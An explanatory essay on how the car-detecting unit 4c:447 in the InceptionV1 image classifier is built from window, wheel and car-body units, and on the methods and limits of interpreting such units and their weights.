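# How window and wheel detectors combine into a car detector inside an image classifier

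## What an image classifier is made of

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "minivan" or "Siberian husky". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations containing millions of adjustable numbers, most of them weights. An automatic training procedure goes through a large collection of labelled pictures, repeatedly making small changes to the weights so that the network returns the right label more often. Training produces a working program but no description of what its intermediate steps compute.

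In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to give such a description for parts of one network, InceptionV1. In a layer near the middle, they found a unit that responds to cars. Its strongest inputs come from units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, with windows exciting it in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no dedicated car unit of this kind, and the car signal continues in several units that mainly detect dogs.

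To follow either half of that, one has to know what a unit is and what it means for one unit to feed another.

### Units, kernels and one formula

A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of grids. The input has three grids, one each for red, green and blue, and in InceptionV1 each is 224 by 224 pixels. Every layer turns the stack it receives into a new stack, in which each grid is the output of one unit (engineers also say "channel", and many papers say "neuron"). A unit applies the same detector at every position, so its output is a map, and the number at each position is the unit's activation there. If a unit responds to wheels, a photograph with a wheel at the lower left should give a high activation at the lower left of the unit's map.

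A unit gets its activation from the units of the layer below. For every pair of units, one below and one above, the network holds a small grid of weights, the kernel, with one weight for each relative position. A 5×5 kernel has 25 of them. The unit above multiplies each nearby activation by the matching weight, adds up the products over all the units below, adds a constant, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative:

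$$a_j(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;\; b_j+\sum_i\sum_{u,v}K_{ij}(u,v)\;a_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

Here $a_j(x,y)$ is the activation of unit $j$, in the upper layer, at column $x$ and row $y$, and $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below. The offsets $u$ and $v$ run from −2 to 2 for a 5×5 kernel. $K_{ij}(u,v)$ is the weight at that offset in the kernel from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is the constant, called the bias. The operation $\max(0,\cdot)$ is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Training sets the weights and biases, which are then fixed, and only the activations change from image to image.

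Suppose only two units in the layer below are active near some position. Unit A has activation 3 one row up, where the kernel's weight for A is 0.5. Unit B has activation 4 one row down, where the kernel's weight for B is 0.25. With a bias of −1, the activation is 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 1.5. If B's activation were instead in the row above, where its weight is −0.5, the sum would be 3 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 − 1 = −1.5. The ReLU would turn this into zero, even though the same parts were present just as strongly, because their arrangement was wrong.

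A positive weight means that activity in the lower unit, at that position, increases the upper unit's weighted sum. Olah and colleagues call this excitation, and they call the effect of a negative weight inhibition. Activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so the sign of the weight determines whether the effect is excitation or inhibition. The ReLU also turns every negative sum into zero, so sums of −0.1 and −50 produce the same output. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this as a worry about studying inhibition through the images that drive a unit most strongly negative, because the next layer receives no information about how negative the sum was.

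*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, the unit in the lower layer and the unit in the upper layer. The weights between any one pair of units form a two-dimensional grid, called a kernel, which can be shown as a small picture. Much of the evidence about the car detector consists of such pictures.

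### InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built the network for the 2014 ImageNet competition. *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) calls it GoogLeNet, but later researchers mostly call it InceptionV1. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the competition version has 1,000 classes. Around a hundred of them are kinds of dog, including separate classes for the very similar Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, which partly explains why the network has so many dog detectors.

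The network is old and tiny by current standards, with about 6.8 million adjustable numbers, based on adding up the table in the 2014 paper. Its small size is a good part of its appeal, because it has only around 10,000 units and a group of people could hope to look at every one.

The network starts with a few ordinary convolutions, followed by nine larger layers named 3a to 5b (many papers write "mixed4c" for 4c). The digit changes where a pooling step halves the grid's width and height by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The grid sizes and unit counts in the table below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from their kernel sizes and step lengths. The table leaves out the opening convolutions and some small steps inside the layers, which partly explains why its units add up to fewer than 10,000.

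| Layer | Grid | Units | Widest region that can affect one activation (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| 3b | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |
| 4a | 14×14 | 512 | 171 |
| 4b | 14×14 | 512 | 235 |
| 4c | 14×14 | 512 | 299 |
| 4d | 14×14 | 528 | 363 |
| 4e | 14×14 | 832 | 427 |
| 5a | 7×7 | 832 | 587 |
| 5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 715 |

The last column gives the size of the receptive field, the patch of the image that an activation depends on. In the first convolution, this patch is 7×7 pixels. Each later layer combines neighbouring activations, so the patch grows. By 4c it can be wider than the whole 224-pixel image, so an activation in the middle of the grid can depend on any pixel. Pixels near the centre of the patch usually count for more, because more paths lead from them to the unit. Neighbouring positions on the 14×14 grid are 16 pixels apart in the image. The top and bottom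 rows of a 5×5 kernel in 4c are therefore centred 64 pixels apart, and "windows above, wheels below" has to work at that scale.

Each of the nine layers splits into four parallel branches that all receive the same input. One branch uses 1×1 kernels, which combine the previous layer's units at a single position. The second uses 3×3 kernels, and the third uses 5×5 kernels. The fourth takes the largest activation in each 3×3 neighbourhood and then applies 1×1 kernels. The layer concatenates the four outputs and passes the result to the next layer.

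Applying 3×3 and 5×5 kernels to hundreds of units takes a lot of computation, so these branches begin with a 1×1 step, the bottleneck, that reduces the input to fewer channels. In the 5×5 branch of 4c, the bottleneck reduces the 512 units of 4b to 24 channels, from which the 5×5 kernels produce 64 units. The formula above therefore applies twice between 4b and 4c in these branches, with a ReLU each time. When Olah and colleagues show "the weights" between a unit in one layer and a unit in the next, they have multiplied the two steps together and ignored the ReLU in between. They disclose this simplification, which makes the pictures approximate.

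The name 4c:447 means unit number 447 of layer 4c. The layer's 512 units come from branches of 128, 256, 64 and 64 units, so if the numbering starts at zero and follows that order, the car detector is the last unit of the 5×5 branch. The order seems right because it also fits the curve detectors in layer 3b. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that all 30 curve-related units of 3b are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues link to have numbers such as 342 and 379, which fall in that branch under the same numbering. A car detector would be unusual in the 5×5 branch of 4c, since Bozoukov (2025) reports in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* that the 5×5 branches from 4b to 4e specialize in animal poses, animal body parts and, in later layers, particular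 species.

### Finding out what a unit responds to

A number like 447 tells nobody anything, and researchers have two standard procedures for replacing it with a description.

Feature visualization starts with random noise and turns it into an image that strongly activates a unit. The network's derivatives show, for all pixels at once, whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the unit's activation. The method changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats until the activation is high.

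Without constraints, this procedure mostly fails. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that it ends in fine-grained noise to which the unit happens to respond strongly. Researchers therefore add constraints. Some blur the image at each step or penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns robust to such changes build up. Still others restrict the search to images that a separate model of natural pictures can generate.

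Researchers can maximize a unit's activation either at one position or over the whole map. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used the whole map. To find out whether a unit responds to more than one kind of thing, they made several images at once and added a term to the objective that favors differences between the images.

Dataset examples are simpler. Researchers run a large set of photographs, usually from ImageNet, through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and look at the photographs that scored highest. They often look at lower-scoring photographs too. Bozoukov, for instance, collects images over a range of activation levels.

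Both procedures end with a set of pictures, and a person then has to say what the pictures have in common.

### From units to circuits

Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares interpreting a network to reading a program in which variables such as "is_window", "is_wheel" and "is_car" have lost their definitions. He argues that a weight makes sense only to someone who already understands the two units it connects. If we know that a weight of 0.3 runs from a wheel detector to a car detector, for example, we can read it as a claim about how the network recognizes cars and check whether that claim is true.

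A circuit is a set of units and the weighted connections between them. The definition in *Zoom In* also allows combinations of units in place of single units, which matters when a signal is spread across several units. Circuits can be any size, but the ones people study are usually small, often with fewer than a dozen members. The car circuit in *Zoom In* connects 4c:447 to three units in 4b and three in 4d.

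### The car detector is not a label

The statements "the network has a car detector" and "the network can label cars" describe different parts of the network. ImageNet has classes for sports car, cab, minivan and pickup, among other vehicles, but no general "car" class, so the car detector, 4c:447, matches none of the labels.

Four more of the large layers, 4d, 4e, 5a and 5b, lie between 4c and the labels. After 5b, the network averages each unit's map into one number, and a last weighted sum turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 scores, one per class. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. An output class therefore has one number for the whole image, while 4c:447 has 196, one for each position of its 14×14 grid. On a photograph of a taxi, a high activation in 4c:447 is one of many numbers that may raise the score for "cab".

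Training also treats output classes and hidden units differently. A photograph's label specifies which output class should score high, but no label specifies what 4c:447 should respond to. Training adjusted the unit's weights to improve the class scores. (The labels influence intermediate layers a little more directly than this suggests, because Szegedy and colleagues attached auxiliary classifiers there to strengthen the training signal.) Good accuracy on minivans therefore would not show that 4c:447 detects cars, and if the network still output "minivan" with the unit switched off, that alone would not show that it doesn't.

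The 2020 finding leaves several questions open. One is whether pictures and a human judgement about them are enough to call a unit a window detector or a wheel detector. Another is whether the car detector needs both windows and wheels. The formula adds up evidence, so a strong enough wheel signal might push the car detector above zero with no window in sight. The weights describe what could flow between two units, which may differ from what does flow on actual photographs, and neither settles what would happen if someone cut the connection. The dog units in 4d are even harder to explain, because once the network has a clean car signal, mixing it into dog units seems to serve little purpose. All of this concerns one unit in one network from 2014, so it remains open whether other networks build car detectors in the same way.

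## What it takes for a unit to detect a window or a wheel

A unit is a wheel detector if it meets four conditions. First, it is strongly active only where there is a wheel. Second, it responds to most wheels. Third, the wheel itself causes the activity, rather than the road below it or the car above it. Fourth, nothing unrelated to wheels activates the unit about as strongly. A part detector is a unit that meets the same four conditions for some part of an object.

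No real unit meets these conditions perfectly, so being a part detector is a matter of degree. In their glossary, Olah and colleagues call a feature "meaningful" if it genuinely responds to something that can be put into words, even if noisily, and "pure" if it responds to only one thing. A unit that responds to both wheels and cat legs is not pure, even if it responds to wheels reliably.

### Look-alikes

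Tyres have tread and many wheels have spokes, so a unit that responds to either texture would be active on most wheels. Olah and colleagues think people misunderstand each other on this point because they lack clear words for the difference between a unit that detects an object and one that only detects a texture correlated with it.

A unit that seems to detect wheels might instead detect whole cars and respond most strongly near the wheels. This is possible because the receptive field in 4b, the layer with the window and wheel units, is 235 pixels wide, which is wider than the entire image. If 4b units worked this way, 4c:447 would be adding up car detectors, and the explanation that it assembles a car from parts would be wrong.

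A unit can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In layer 4e, two layers after the car detector, unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that these share no subtle property, since the visualizations show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Such units make circuits very hard to read. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

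Olah illustrated the general problem with another unit in 4b, number 409. The photographs that activate it show dog heads, but dog heads come with snouts and fur, so the unit could instead be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for some kind of fur that occurs only on heads. Olah used feature visualization to distinguish these possibilities. The optimized image contains a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, and if the unit responded to snouts alone, adding eyes would not have raised its activation. This is decent evidence that the unit detects heads, though eyes might also add a little to the activation of a unit that mostly responds to snouts.

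To help tell whether a wheel unit responds to wheels, tread texture or the rest of the car, useful test images would include a spare tyre leaning against a wall, a flat sheet of tread, and a car standing in grass that hides its wheels.

### Seven kinds of evidence

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors in layer 3b really detect curves, and they offer the list as a toolkit for other units. Applied to a supposed wheel unit, it looks like this:

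1. Feature visualization. Everything in the optimized image is there because it raised the activation, so a picture full of rings and spokes shows that rings and spokes cause activity. That would rule out a unit that responds only to the asphalt near wheels. It reveals little about the weaker activations that ordinary photographs produce.
2. Dataset examples. These show whether real wheels activate the unit, and whether a second kind of image does so too. They are bad at separating the wheel from the car, because most wheels in photographs have a vehicle attached.
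3. Synthetic images. For curves, the researchers drew curves of many orientations and curvatures on varying backgrounds. For wheels, one could render a wheel without a car, or tread without a wheel, which goes straight at the texture and whole-car readings. The test excludes only the alternatives that somebody thought of drawing.
4. Joint tuning. If one rotates a picture that activates a curve detector, the activation fades and the detector for the next orientation takes over, so the units form a family. A wheel seen from the side looks much the same after rotation. One would have to turn the car in three dimensions instead, and a family of whole-car detectors could pass that test too.
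5. Feature implementation, meaning the weights that lead into the unit. Positive weights from curve detectors, arranged in a ring, would favour a shape over a texture. A second group of strong inputs, say from fur detectors, would expose a polysemantic unit. Even for the curve detectors, many smaller weights remain unexplained.
6. Feature use, meaning the units that take input from this one. A wheel unit should feed detectors of things that have wheels, but a tread detector might well do the same.
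7. Handwritten circuits. One sets the weights by hand and checks whether the result behaves like the original, as Olah and colleagues did for curves. A wheel unit would need handwritten versions of everything beneath it as well.

Olah and colleagues concede that even the full set of tests doesn't rule out that a unit also responds to some rare second stimulus. They also acknowledge that several of the tests take a lot of effort for high-level units, although they suggest that one could render dog heads at different angles from a 3D model. They think the arguments from circuits remain easy to apply, and they consider visualization plus dataset examples "already quite a strong argument".

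For the car's window, wheel and body units, the 2020 essay offers feature visualizations and the weights into the car detector, which show how the units are used. It doesn't describe synthetic wheels, a tuning test, how the layer below builds these units, or a handwritten version. It also doesn't discuss dataset examples for these three units, though they are easy to collect for any unit of a public network. Such gaps aren't unusual. In his talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

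Relying on feature use is somewhat circular, because the label "wheel" makes the weights into the car detector look sensible, and the sensible weights then count as evidence for the label. The weights are still evidence, because a unit's visualization does not determine where its outgoing weights are positive. The wheel unit could have excited the car detector at the top of the detector's input window, but it does so at the bottom, where a car's wheels usually are. However, a detector of tread, or of the dark lower edge of a car, could have the same weights.

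### Counting part detectors

Examining only a few striking units risks cherry-picking, and researchers had tried to count part detectors well before 2020. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) studied a version of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, that had been further trained to locate objects. For comparison, they used 105 kinds of part from 16 kinds of object in PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs with hand-drawn outlines of object parts.

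Every local peak in a unit's map counted as a detection of the part. A unit's receptive field is a large square and a wheel may be small, so a regression fitted for each unit and part turned the peak into a box of a suitable size and position. A box was correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box was at least 40% of the area the two cover together. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the unit detects most instances of the part and its false alarms activate it less strongly than its correct detections.

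In the last convolutional layer, the best single unit for each part scored 19 on average. Pooling several units per part, chosen by a search algorithm, raised the average to 24. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues said a part "emerges" if its pooled score exceeds 30, and 34 of the 105 parts did. A version of AlexNet trained only for classification, as InceptionV1 was, had almost the same average, 23. Small parts such as headlights, eyes and tails mostly failed. Wheels did fairly well, with a single unit reaching 57 for bicycle wheels and about 16 pooled units reaching 39 for car wheels. Some units detected the wheels of both cars and bicycles, which a whole-car detector would not do.

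If anything, these scores overstate how well the units detect parts. The test used only crops around the right kind of object, taken from the network's own training images, so a wheel unit could not lose points for responding to a clock on a wall. Cropping also makes the position of a part predictable. One unit in AlexNet's first layer, where units respond to patches 11 pixels wide, scored 73 for the body of a bottle, which reflects the regression more than the unit's ability to detect bottles. For bicycle wheels, the best first-layer unit scored only 14, so most of the 57 seems to reflect something the later layers have learned.

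In the same study, an annotator also looked at the ten photographs with the highest activations for each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and each kind of object, and judged whether the active regions showed the same thing in at least seven. On average, 7% of the units responded to a part with a name, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to colours, textures, pieces of parts or several parts together. About 78% had no common theme. Even so, 59 of the annotated parts had a detector by this test, compared with 34 by average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the leniency of the test, since looking only at the top ten photographs leaves out a unit's false alarms and weaker responses.

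One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. These may share a property that people don't notice. One candidate is that they are all at the bottom of an object and touch the ground. A unit that detects the parts an object stands on would be useful to a car detector, and on photographs of cars it would look exactly like a wheel detector.

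Only 7% of units detect parts, but part detectors may seem more common because researchers tend to look at the important units. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one unit's map to zero at a time and measured how far the score for an object class fell. On average, only 9 of the 256 units made a clear difference to a given class, and 40% of those were part detectors. Blacking out parts of the photographs also showed that object parts matter, with doors and wheels mattering most for cars and windows for buses.

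Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which most labels apply to individual pixels. Its labels include 584 objects, 234 parts and 47 textures. For each unit $k$, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarges the map to the size of the image, and marks the region $M_k$ above the threshold. It then compares this region with the region $L_c$ that carries the label $c$, summing over the images:

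$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counts as a detector for $c$ if the score exceeds 0.04, and it receives the label with the highest score. This threshold is low. If the unit's regions and the labelled wheels cover equal areas, an overlap of about 8% of either area is enough. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of networks stable. Because each unit keeps only its highest-scoring label, any second concept it detects is not recorded.

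Human raters then checked the labels for a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes. Among the units that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the layer before, the figures were 59% and 82%. Human annotators had called one unit in that earlier layer a window detector, while the method labelled it "chequered", a texture. A façade with rows of windows is also a chequered surface, so both descriptions fit, and the overlap score doesn't show which property causes the unit to activate.

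Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts any better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures by applying a rotation $Q$ to the layer's output $f(x)$. A rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network can undo it and return the same answers, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A fixed procedure assigned the labels, so wishful human judgment cannot explain the drop.

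### Automatic labels and their errors

Newer tools use language models and image-text models to label units, and checking those labels has become a separate problem. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) applied two simple sanity checks to the usual methods of scoring labels. Many scores stayed the same even after massive changes to the data that records which images contain the labelled concept.

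In most studies with human raters, the raters judge only whether a label fits the images with the highest activations, so a unit could be labelled "wheel" without activating for most wheels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated how well a unit's activation correlates with the presence of the labelled thing across all images. Raters' mistakes make this difficult. In a trial with five units that had unambiguous labels such as "lizard", raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If one image in a hundred contains a wheel, that error rate means roughly fifteen images are wrongly marked as containing a wheel for every one correctly marked. The study therefore combined several ratings per image using a statistical model of the raters' errors.

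In a comparison of popular labelling methods on two vision models, Linear Explanations performed best overall, beating recent methods that rely on language models. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, for example 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Because the method can assign several concepts to a unit, its success fits the suspicion that many units have no single correct label, although it doesn't prove it.

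*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested how well a unit's label predicts its activations. Higher scores mean the predictions are closer to the real activations, and visual units scored only 0.160, even though the labels and the test images both came from each unit's twenty strongest examples. The models it tested process text as well as images, so the figure does not carry over directly to a classifier like InceptionV1.

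In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address look-alikes more directly by adding images that resemble a unit's strongest examples but hardly activate it. For a wheel unit, one such image would be a car with hidden wheels, which would count against the label "car". They find this simple addition powerful and underused. Polysemantic units are still a weak point. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to generate labels over repeated rounds. Its developers report state-of-the-art results but warn that it may explore only one of a polysemantic unit's meanings.

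### Predicting a unit's responses

Another way to test a unit, without using labels, is to check whether people who have seen the images that activate it strongly can predict its response to new ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this with 767 units from nine networks, including InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then had to choose which of two new photographs activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

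People were right about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and they did worse in every network when the images were feature visualizations. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than InceptionV1.

The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, where the two test photographs have the most extreme activations in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, both variants of ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by taking test photographs from around the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than about 99% of other photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were visualizations.

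This makes the label "wheel" less reliable, because the car detector adds up all its inputs' activations, including moderate ones far below those in a gallery of top images. It is hard to say how much less reliable. Zimmermann and colleagues drew their units at random and found large differences between units of the same network, while Olah and colleagues chose the car circuit as an illustration. Its part units may well be more predictable than average, but that remains to be measured.

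### Visualizations and photographs

Much of the argument in the 2020 essay depends on feature visualization. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) question whether the method can support it. They argue that if a visualization explains how a network processes photographs of cats, the network should process the visualization in much the same way as those photographs.

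They tested this in an unmodified InceptionV1. They chose the output classes because we know what each of those units should respond to. At each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations from a class's visualization and those from photographs of the class. They rescaled it so that 1 means "as similar as two photographs of the same class" and 0 means "as similar as photographs of different classes". The value stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So in the middle layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to a cat visualization. By a simple count of layers, 4b is in the first two thirds.

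Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They recommend it for exploring but not for confirming, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples.

The conclusion seems too strong for a unit in 4b. The experiment used visualizations of output classes, which are many layers later, and a visualization of a wheel unit may not do as badly. Optimized images also have odd colours and no normal background, which would lower the similarity in early layers even if the important shapes were right. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but argue that layers that supposedly respond to object parts should still agree. That objection is hard to dismiss for anyone who identifies a wheel detector by looking at its visualization.

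Circuit evidence partly answers this concern. The weights are the same for every image, so if a wheel unit has strong positive weights from curve detectors arranged in a ring, those weights also apply to photographs. But a visualization may activate the unit through connections that photographs hardly use. Interpreting the weights also requires knowing what the units in earlier layers respond to, and those labels rest partly on visualizations as well. This regress ends at the first layer, where the weights apply directly to pixels and, as Olah notes, can be read without first interpreting any other unit. He and his colleagues followed the chain most of the way down for the curve detectors in 3b, but the 2020 essay doesn't extend it to the wheel unit, which is two layers further up.

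## The connections into the car detector, read from the weights

Three units in layer 4b are the main inputs of the car detector, 4c:447. Olah and colleagues label them windows, car body and wheels, and they draw the kernel of each one to show where it excites or inhibits the car detector:

| Unit | Label | Excites the car detector | Inhibits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4b:237 | windows | at the top | at the bottom |
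| 4b:491 | car body | especially at the bottom | none noted |
| 4b:373 | wheels | at the bottom | at the top |

Top and bottom are positions in the 5×5 kernel, so an active window unit one or two grid steps above a point raises the car detector's sum at that point, and an active window unit below the point lowers it.

The kernel is a suitable size for a car seen from the side. If an ordinary saloon fills the 224-pixel width of the image, its windows are roughly 40 pixels above the centres of its wheels, which is two and a half steps on the 14×14 grid. Both parts then fit inside the kernel, and the activation should peak at about the height of the door handles. In a close-up of one door, the window and the wheel could be too far apart to fit, though this limit isn't sharp because 4b units respond to large patches of the image.

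If the units in 4b are numbered in the order that Szegedy and colleagues' table lists the branches, the window and wheel units belong to its 3×3 branch and the car-body unit to its pooling branch. Pooling discards the arrangement of features within each 3×3 neighbourhood, so the car-body unit may respond to a loose mixture of car surfaces, unless units in 4a already detect some of the arrangement. None of the three inputs would come from the 5×5 branch of 4b, which is a little unusual because Bozoukov found signs of circuits that run from the 5×5 branch of one layer to that of the next.

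### Finding the three inputs

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which later recovered the same units automatically, describes the original search as manual. Olah's team made feature visualizations of individual units, picked out a car detector in layer 4c, and found that the three units in layer 4b with the largest weights into it also respond to parts of cars.

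To repeat this analysis, one first labels the units at both ends with the methods of the previous section, then sorts all 512 units of 4b by the size of their weights into 4c:447. One then draws the kernel of each top-ranked unit as a grid of 25 cells, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones, to see where each colour lies. The kernel of 4b:373, the wheel detector, is positive at the bottom and negative at the top, so wheels count in favour of a car if they are low and against it if they are high.

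Sorting the inputs requires reducing each one's 25 weights to a single number, and the order can depend on the measure used. Suppose one kernel has a single weight of 1 and 24 zeros, while another has 25 weights of 0.3. The first ranks higher by largest weight, 1 to 0.3, but the second ranks higher by the square root of the sum of squares, 1.5 to 1. Olah and colleagues don't specify which measure they used. The choice wouldn't matter for inputs far ahead of the rest, but it could decide which unit comes third and which fourth.

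The size of a weight also depends on a partly arbitrary scale. If we multiplied the wheel unit's bias and every weight into the unit by 10, and divided every weight out of it by 10, its activations would be ten times larger, because $\max(0,10z)=10\max(0,z)$, and the smaller outgoing weights would exactly compensate. The network's output would not change for any image, but the wheel unit would drop far down the ranking. Training probably keeps the scales of different units within a moderate range, but we can't check this from a ranking by weights alone, only with methods that also use the activations.

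Even so, the ranking is evidence, because the sorting step doesn't use the labels. If 25 of the 512 units in 4b respond to something found on cars, three units drawn at random would all be among those 25 about once in ten thousand draws. Olah and colleagues chose this unit as an illustration, so other units may well have less tidy inputs, but picking the best case out of a few hundred would not by itself produce such a match.

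The car circuit's layout, with windows above and wheels below, forms horizontal bands, but probably not for the same reason that kernels do in the network's last few layers. In networks that average each unit's map at the end, as InceptionV1 does, the kernels in those layers all form horizontal bands. *Visualizing Weights* shows this with units from 5b, which is four layers after the car detector's layer, 4c. The article's examples of kernels with "nice spatial structures" come from 4d, right after 4c. Banding also wouldn't explain why the positive band is at the top for windows and at the bottom for wheels. Drawing the kernels of a few dozen other 4c units would be a further check. If most of them had bands, the layout of the car circuit would be less impressive.

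### Why the labels have to come first

A first-layer unit with positive weights on the left of its kernel and negative weights on the right responds to an edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right. We can see this from the weights without a label.

From the second layer on, each weight multiplies the activation of another unit, whose number is arbitrary. If we shuffled the 512 units of 4b and reordered the weights into and out of them to match, the network would do exactly the same thing, but the window unit might now be number 12. So we can't learn anything about windows or cars just from knowing that unit 12 has positive weights at the top of a kernel.

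*Visualizing Weights* includes a method that works without labels. It uses non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the hundreds of kernels leading into a unit as mixtures of a few shared patterns. With three patterns, one can print them in red, green and blue as a single small picture. For the car detector, such a picture might have one colour above another, which would be a sign that training had produced some spatial order. The article recommends the method as a quick check for such order. The picture would not show whether the upper colour stood for windows or for something else, such as dog ears.

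*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) describes a unit that responds to a dog's head facing right and feeds a unit that responds to a head together with a neck. The kernel connecting them is a grid with a patch of positive weights on one side. Knowing what both units respond to makes it possible to interpret the patch, which is on the side of the neck where the head belongs.

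Interpreting the weights correctly depends on labelling the units correctly. If 4b:373 turned out to detect whatever an object stands on, for instance, the same kernels would also fit a detector for glass-fronted cabinets on legs. Bozoukov attributes the limited success of earlier circuit work in the later layers to polysemantic units, which give a kernel several interpretations.

### The step that the drawn kernel skips

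The kernels in the table above are not stored anywhere in the network, because signals from 4b pass through the 24-channel bottleneck before they reach the 5×5 branch of 4c, where the car detector seems to be. The network first computes each bottleneck channel $c$ from the 4b units at a single position:

$$h_c(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;b_c+\sum_{i=1}^{512}P_{ic}\,a_i(x,y)\Big)$$

$P_{ic}$ is the weight from unit $i$ of 4b to channel $c$, and $b_c$ is the channel's bias. The car detector then applies a 5×5 kernel $Q_c$ to each of the 24 channels and adds up the results. To get one kernel per 4b unit, researchers multiply the two sets of weights along every route and add up the routes:

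$$K_i(u,v)=\sum_{c=1}^{24}P_{ic}\,Q_c(u,v)$$

*Visualizing Weights* calls the result an expanded weight and, in practice, computes it as a derivative. The method replaces each nonlinear step between the two units with the closest linear one, then calculates how much the upper unit's value would change with the lower unit's activation. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes treating bottlenecks the same way in the earliest of the nine large layers.

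The shortcut is useful because 512 units are compressed into 24 channels, so most channels carry a mixture of signals. A diagram of the car circuit that included them would connect windows and wheels to 24 channels, most of which nobody can name. Skipping a layer can also reveal patterns that are hard to see one step at a time. For example, unit 208 of layer 3b responds to patches that are black and white in the middle. Its direct inputs distinguish black and white from colour, and expanding the weights one layer further back shows that together these inputs respond to the absence of colour in the centre.

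However, the formula for $K_i$ leaves out the ReLU, so it treats every channel as if it could be negative. Two small examples, with invented weights and zero biases, show what can go wrong.

Suppose the wheel unit has a weight of 1 into channel A and −1 into channel B, and the car detector weights each channel by 0.5. The expanded weight is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the cell in the drawing is blank. On a photograph where only the wheel unit is active, with activation 2, channel A has the value 2. Channel B would be −2, but the ReLU sets it to zero. The car detector's sum rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the wheel unit excites the car detector even though the drawing doesn't show it.

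Without channel A, the expanded weight is −0.5, but the wheel unit inhibits the car detector only when another unit has raised channel B above zero. If channel B is at 3, for example, the wheel unit reduces it to 1, and the car detector's sum falls by 1. If nothing else is active, channel B is already at zero and the wheel unit can't lower it.

"Wheels at the top inhibit" could describe either of two mechanisms. Wheels may excite a channel with negative weights into the car detector, so a wheel in the wrong place lowers the sum whatever else is in the image. Or wheels may suppress a channel with positive weights into the car detector, which has an effect only if something else has activated that channel. The expanded kernel is the same in both cases. Listing the 24 products behind a cell would distinguish them, but Olah and colleagues don't give such a list for this circuit.

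*Visualizing Weights* reports an error of this kind in the real network. Unit 345 of layer 3b responds to boundaries between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, whichever side the detail is on. It combines units that respond to detail on one side with units that respond to detail on the other. Fine detail two layers back therefore excites unit 345 by some routes and inhibits it by others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the unit seems to have no connection to fine detail, even though it depends mostly on it.

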